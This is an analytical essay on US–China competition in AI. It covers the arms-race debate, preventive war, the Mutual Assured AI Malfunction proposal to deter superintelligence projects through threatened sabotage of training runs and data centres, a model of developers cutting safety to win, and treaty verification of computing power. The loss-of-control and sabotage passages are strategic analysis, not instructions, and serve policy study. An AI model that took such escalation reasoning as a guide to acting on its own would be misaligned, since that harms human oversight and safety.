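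Scharre rejects the label "arms race" but still thinks the competition is dangerous. States can be in a security dilemma without an arms race, and both can end up worse off. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and the weapons increased suffering on both sides without giving either a great military advantage. With AI, Scharre worries most about speed. If one side lets machines make decisions faster than people can, the other may feel it has to do the same, even if the decisions are worse. Automated trading has already caused "flash crashes" in financial markets. Regulators can halt trading, but no regulator can halt a battle between two armies. Political leaders might then be unable to limit a war that neither side had meant to widen. This danger depends on how armed forces use AI, and it could arise even if their budgets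 hardly grew.

Research on arms races plays only a small part in this debate. Scharre cites Wallace, Jervis and Glaser, and the essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses Glaser's term. Lewis uses the battleship race mainly to explain where the phrase came from. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", invokes the space race, which had a clear finish, a Moon landing.

### Does racing deter or provoke?

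The AI Action Plan makes global dominance in AI the goal of American policy. Politicians in both parties use similar language. Vice President JD Vance has said that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer has warned that a country behind in AI would fall behind "everywhere". Hegseth argues that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. These statements compare the danger of losing with the drawbacks of regulation or unreliable AI, and leave out the chance that racing could provoke a war.

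Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller case for racing in a 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should build a "healthy lead" and could then use part of it for safety, for example by slowing down to make sure its systems were under control. The lead would also let it negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could make a totalitarian government permanent.

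Rendall and colleagues find several unstated assumptions in this plan. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it. The United States would then have to pressure China into accepting its terms, or disarm it with tolerable losses. The United States would also have to want a safety regime once it was ahead, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

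Tirpitz had expected much the same of the German fleet, but Britain did not give way. The comparison is imperfect because Germany was the weaker naval power, while the United States is ahead in AI. Still, the argument for a lead depends on how the rival reacts, which Glaser's four features help to judge.

The United States has more money and better chips, but it may be unable to keep its discoveries to itself. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson note that OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining its methods, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Once competitors saw that the approach worked, they knew where to put their effort. Chinese firms have also trained models on the outputs of American ones. The American company Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges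 with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, but those depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy.

The offence–defence balance has so far favoured restraint. In GW Research, Glaser argued that the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons let the United States and China protect their vital interests however much China grows, and that overreacting to Chinese military growth could set off the spiral that Americans fear. AI could change this if it allowed one side to find the other's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or to build an impenetrable missile defence. Rendall and colleagues report that analysts disagree about whether this is possible. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligent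 system. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks, which makes them hard to disable with a cyberattack. If these writers are right, neither country needs to lead in AI to be safe from conquest, and the case for racing whatever the risk is much weaker.

Offensive and defensive weapons are harder to tell apart with AI than with ships. A model that finds flaws in software can help repair a network or break into one. Outsiders also cannot easily see what it can do, whereas British observers could at least try to count the hulls in German yards. Missy Cummings, an AI expert quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay, warns that a state could fake progress and lead its rivals to chase abilities that nobody has. A government may therefore arm against a threat that does not exist, as the United States did over the missile gap, and will struggle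 to reassure anyone about its own plans.

The remaining factor is how each side views the other's motives, and critics of the race story think the story makes those views worse. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the idea of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) traces how leading AI companies and their investors first promised benefits for all of humanity, then over about two years moved towards describing a zero-sum contest that needed support from the national security establishment. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

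A warning about a rival can be true even if the company giving it stands to profit. British shipbuilders would have profited from the Navy Scare of 1909 whether or not Germany was a threat. But when outsiders cannot check a rival's strength, as with AI, governments depend more on people who claim to know it, so those people's motives matter more.

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing. Arbel and Tokson make the same argument and call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. In their view, Beijing sees each American investment as a threat, and the Chinese response then looks like proof that the race was real all along. This is the spiral model applied to AI, and it depends on China wanting security more than dominance. If Chinese leaders already intend to dominate, American restraint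 would not end the contest, and the United States might lose its lead.

Arbel and Tokson make a second argument that doesn't depend on China's motives. If rivals can soon copy every advance, no lead is permanent, and the only lasting way to "win" would be to disable the other country by force or the threat of force. They want advocates of winning to say openly whether they mean this. Their strongest opponents would reply that an AI able to improve itself could widen a small lead faster than anyone could copy it. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because returns on research usually diminish and progress would still depend on hardware and electricity.

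### China's position

Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. American policy has not been consistent with an all-out race either, since the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

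The evidence about China is weaker than it looks, because a government that wanted superintelligence for military dominance would have good reasons to hide that aim. Chinese public discussion may also be changing. Rendall and colleagues cite, among other reports, an October 2025 NBC News story that described China as starting to talk about superintelligence and a December 2025 *Nature* piece on a Chinese plan to lead the world in regulating AI. A government can pursue both superintelligence and leadership in regulation, and such leadership is itself a form of influence.

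China is competing in AI more broadly. Lewis, who rejects the arms race label, writes that China believes it must surpass the United States to regain its former standing, and that it hopes to close any gap in AI by 2030. Lewis also describes China's technology plans as long-standing and American ones as erratic. Some Chinese scholars also expect AI to transform war. According to Scharre, they have written of a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. American writers call a similar idea "hyperwar". If planners in both countries expect such a war, each country has a reason to automate before the other does, even if neither wants to fight.

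China may therefore be competing hard in commercial and military AI without racing to superintelligence. If so, the United States has reason to invest and to protect its technology, but not to treat every delay as a possible defeat.

A government can also try to show that it does not want a race. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States should share methods for keeping AI under control, even without a treaty, because no country gains if a rival loses control of its systems. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In Glaser's terms, such a step gives the rival information about the state's motives without weakening the state's own defence much.

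The United States and China find it hardest to reassure each other over Taiwan. In 2011, Glaser called it the most volatile point between the two countries, because China gives unification top priority and sees American protection of the island as a threat to its vital interests. Taiwan now produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Sample's finding that territorial disputes escalate more often than others somewhat supports that concern, although the pattern for major powers comes mostly from before 1945.

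## Fear of a decisive AI lead: preventive attack, sabotage and treaties

The statistical studies count weapons that states have already paid for, but a government may also go to war over the strength it expects a rival to have later, as Moltke wished to do in 1914 before Russia finished expanding its army. Political scientists call this a preventive war, and it can happen without an arms race. Levy argues in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* that the motive depends on how fast leaders expect their state to decline, how far behind they expect it to end up, how likely a later war seems, and their chances of winning.

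Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points, and a war would do 10 points of damage to each. One state is declining, and its chance of winning a war will fall from 50 per cent today to 10 per cent in ten years. Fighting now is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to it. If it waits, its rival could expect 90 − 10 = 80 from a war and would accept no less in a negotiation, which leaves the declining state with 20 at most. The rival could promise today not to press its advantage, but nothing would force it to keep the promise. The declining state therefore does better by fighting now, although both would gain from a peaceful division that lasted. If the damage to each were 60 instead of 10, fighting now would be worse for the declining state than giving up the whole prize. Much of the argument about AI and war depends on whether nuclear weapons will keep the damage from a war that high.

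### The Thucydides Trap

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, popularized a broader version of this idea in *Destined for War* (2017). The Greek historian Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Allison found 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war, as Germany's challenge to Britain did in 1914. Allison calls this pattern the "Thucydides Trap" and warns that the United States and China could fall into it.

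Critics mainly object to how Allison chose the cases. Historians remember rivalries that ended in a great war better than rises that passed quietly, so a list of famous rivalries will make war look too common. Wallace's study had a similar weakness, since he looked for build-ups only before serious disputes. All 12 of Allison's wars also began before 1945, and the two later cases stayed peaceful. The British–German case fits poorly too. Allison lists Germany as the rising power, but its generals wanted war because they expected to fall behind Russia. The figure of 12 in 16 is therefore a poor guide to the odds of war between the United States and China, though fear of decline did help to cause some of these wars.

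### Would a government attack to stop a rival's AI?

If superintelligence works as Aschenbrenner expects, it could shift power faster than any army reform. In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether states would fight over artificial general intelligence (AGI). They consider how large and sudden the expected shift is, whether an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, a decisive military advantage, and a lasting lead for whoever gets it first. Burdette and Demelash still judge the probability of war to be low.

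Leaders may not expect such a shift. Clark (2025) points out in *Import AI 430* that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind will think it has time to catch up. Chinese leaders might even want the United States to develop advanced AI first. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller suggests in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that China could let American companies do the pioneering work, steal the results and use them more effectively. China would then have a reason not to attack, because an attack would interrupt the research it hoped to copy.

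An attack might also fail or be too risky. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over research that looks harmless. They also think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That scepticism seems the least reliable of these restraints, since President Trump declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues accept that a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Data centres are already military targets. Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, though it did so during a war that had already begun.

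Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to start a war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This is plausible because a state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do and might use it in the attack, while a state without it would be risking war based on a forecast. If they are right, an American lead would not remove the danger of preventive war, because the United States itself might attack.

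### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Aschenbrenner as writing that the advantage from superintelligence "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Fearon disagrees in another chapter of the Perry World House volume.

To prevent retaliation, a first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of machines and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Even a high chance of destroying each target leaves a much lower chance of destroying them all. If an attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of sinking each of 12 submarines, it would sink all 12 only 54 per cent of the time. The defender could lower the odds further with decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not rule out retaliation, because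 a country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory, as traffickers do with drugs.

Fearon also doubts that economic growth from AI would let a country conquer a nuclear power. North Korea has 7 per cent of the US population and a tiny fraction of its economic output, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that any country could easily build a large enough lead, as do Arbel and Tokson.

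Fearon's case against conquest is strong, but it is less reassuring about crises. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, that the other side would respond with countermeasures that carry their own dangers, and that each side might fear the other would fire first. Mueller adds that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than its actual capabilities, so Fearon's argument makes war less likely only if the governments concerned accept it.

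Chip controls and Taiwan could combine several of these dangers. American export controls are meant to keep China behind in computing power, which gives Chinese leaders a reason to expect decline. If China cannot buy the advanced chips that Taiwan makes for American companies, it has less to lose from a war that stops their production. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 after an American oil embargo had left it with shrinking reserves and a choice between fighting soon and giving way. China's position is less desperate because it makes chips of its own and the United States has repeatedly loosened the controls. But a war over Taiwan could also begin for reasons unrelated to AI, and Mueller notes that either side might then attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or to force concessions.

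### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" that deters nuclear war.

In MAIM, a state threatens to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence because the rival could use the AI to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling the training of a model. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to physical strikes. Because each government knows that its rivals can do this, it expects to lose an enormously expensive project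 before the project succeeds, and so does not try for dominance.

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose several measures to keep such a standoff stable. Governments would explain their escalating responses in advance, so that nobody mistook limited sabotage for the start of a general war. They would also build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of the activity inside to prevent attacks based on false alarms.

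Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, whereas there is no obvious point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. Deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat to punish whoever crosses it, and David Abecassis finds in *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that MAIM does not yet meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Mueller notes that a precise line also has a drawback, because an opponent can safely go right up to it.

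The problem is worse because a country's progress in AI is hard to judge from outside. A rival can count the buildings in a data centre complex, but a decisive advance may come from better software running on the same machines. The rival could therefore attack too late, or attack a project that was never a threat. It may also be threatening the wrong people. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States, although the government would probably become more involved if China began sabotage.

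Sabotage small enough to hide may do little damage, while an attack large enough to stop a programme would be hard to deny and could lead to war. Threatening the attacker's own AI projects might not deter such an attack. Drawing on *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), Mueller observes that a state losing the race might gladly give up its own weaker programme to destroy the leader's. That willingness makes its threat of sabotage more believable, as MAIM requires, but it also gives the state a reason to carry out the threat, whereas in a nuclear standoff both sides lose by attacking.

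Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They think states are likely to threaten sabotage anyway, so the practical task is to make those threats less dangerous. This is a good answer to people who dislike the idea of sabotage, but a weaker one to people who think sabotage would fail, because a government that expects its cyberattacks to achieve little may keep racing or go straight to missile strikes.

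Other writers would rather make attacks pointless. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to deter attacks without slowing progress. Burdette and Demelash also favour dispersed, protected data centres with spare capacity.

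These proposals conflict with MAIM, which works only if data centres stay vulnerable. Protecting American data centres would make a Chinese attack less likely to succeed, but it would also deprive China of its means of stopping a project it feared. The effect on the risk of war depends on whether Chinese leaders think they could tolerate an American lead. If they do not, they might attack before the protection was finished.

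### Racing and accidents

An AI race could also end in disaster without an attack, if developers neglect safety to finish first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first modeled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

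Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by *d*. To overtake, the second team must cut its safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is also roughly what winning would then be worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking does not pay as long as

*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity (*d*/*e*), or full safety if its lead is at least as large as *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent.

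A larger lead also makes the race safer in this model, which supports Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of an American lead on safety. But the leader has to be able to keep its lead, and Arbel and Tokson doubt that it can. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind takes more risks. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a later model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched rivals are again especially dangerous. In that model, spending on safety can raise the risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

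Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which would require defeating even a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. But a rival that expected this would have a strong reason to attack first, and losing control of such a powerful system would be catastrophic. If AI instead spreads gradually, as industrial technology did, the first country to develop it may gain no decisive advantage, and there is less reason to accept the dangers of a race. Someone who believes a rival will race regardless can still reply that losing the race would be worse than accepting those dangers.

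That reply depends on what kind of game the two countries are playing. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) introduces the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In that case, reliable information that the other side is holding back can be enough to stop the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race can create conditions for cooperation.

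Losing control of an AI is an accident that two companies in the same country could cause by competing, without any hostile government. It is a separate danger from war, which could start with a preventive strike or a battle over Taiwan even if every AI system worked as intended. Under MAIM, however, a government might attack because it feared that a rival was about to lose control of an AI.

### Treaties that limited arms

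Governments have sometimes agreed to limit weapons they could count. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan accepted a ratio of 5:5:3 in capital ships, with France and Italy at about 1.75 each. They scrapped dozens of ships, stopped most new construction for ten years and limited replacements to 35,000 tons each. Battleships suited such an agreement because they took years to build and were hard to hide, and negotiators could compare their tonnage.

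The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed to build those instead. Japan also came to resent its lower ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in 1972 after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One, an interim agreement, largely froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Each side could count the other's missile silos and submarines from satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the counting. But the agreement did not limit warheads, so both countries kept fitting several to each missile.

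The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors each, and later to one site. This kept both countries vulnerable to retaliation, so neither could safely strike first. Under MAIM, governments would leave their data centres vulnerable for a similar reason. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and Fearon thinks this contributed to Russia's work on weapons that can get around missile defences, such as the nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon.

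Being able to count each other's weapons may not be enough to get rivals to negotiate limits. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compares the superpowers, which did negotiate limits, with Britain and France, which competed at sea in the nineteenth century and never did. Neither the quality of intelligence nor a common measure of strength explained the difference. The superpowers tied their arms competition to the rest of their diplomacy, while Britain and France largely kept the two separate. The comparison covers only two cases, and Haldane's failure in Berlin in 1912 suggests that wider disputes can also prevent an arms agreement.

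A treaty's terms also have to look fair. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan. According to work that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb. If the United States proposed an AI treaty while it had a commanding lead, China might similarly see it as an attempt to make that lead permanent.

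### What inspectors could count in AI

Computing power is the best candidate for treaty monitoring. In the Perry World House volume, the policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that a few companies make most advanced chips, and that large data centres use enough land and electricity to be noticed. Governments can already estimate roughly how much computing power their rivals have. But a country can use data centres in another country, and outside observers probably cannot tell whether the chips are doing civilian or military work.

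Brundage suggests several ways to check what AI developers are doing. Special hardware could confirm, without revealing an AI system's secrets, that the system had not changed in forbidden ways. Inspectors could also account for how each large group of chips is used. A chip can perform only so many calculations per second, so the more work inspectors can confirm, the less capacity is left for secret projects. If a company has 100,000 chips and inspectors can confirm the use of 95 per cent of their capacity, the equivalent of 5,000 chips remains unaccounted for as "dark compute".

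Such inspections would need careful design, because detailed knowledge of a data centre would also help a rival steal from it or attack it. Governments would learn about each other's restraint as well as their capabilities, so the inspections need not have the harmful effect that Armstrong and his colleagues found. A fixed limit on dark compute would still weaken over time. If better algorithms made training ten times more efficient, 5,000 hidden chips could do what had once required 50,000, much as the missile launchers counted in 1972 came to carry more warheads. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would require them to agree on how fast the algorithms were improving.
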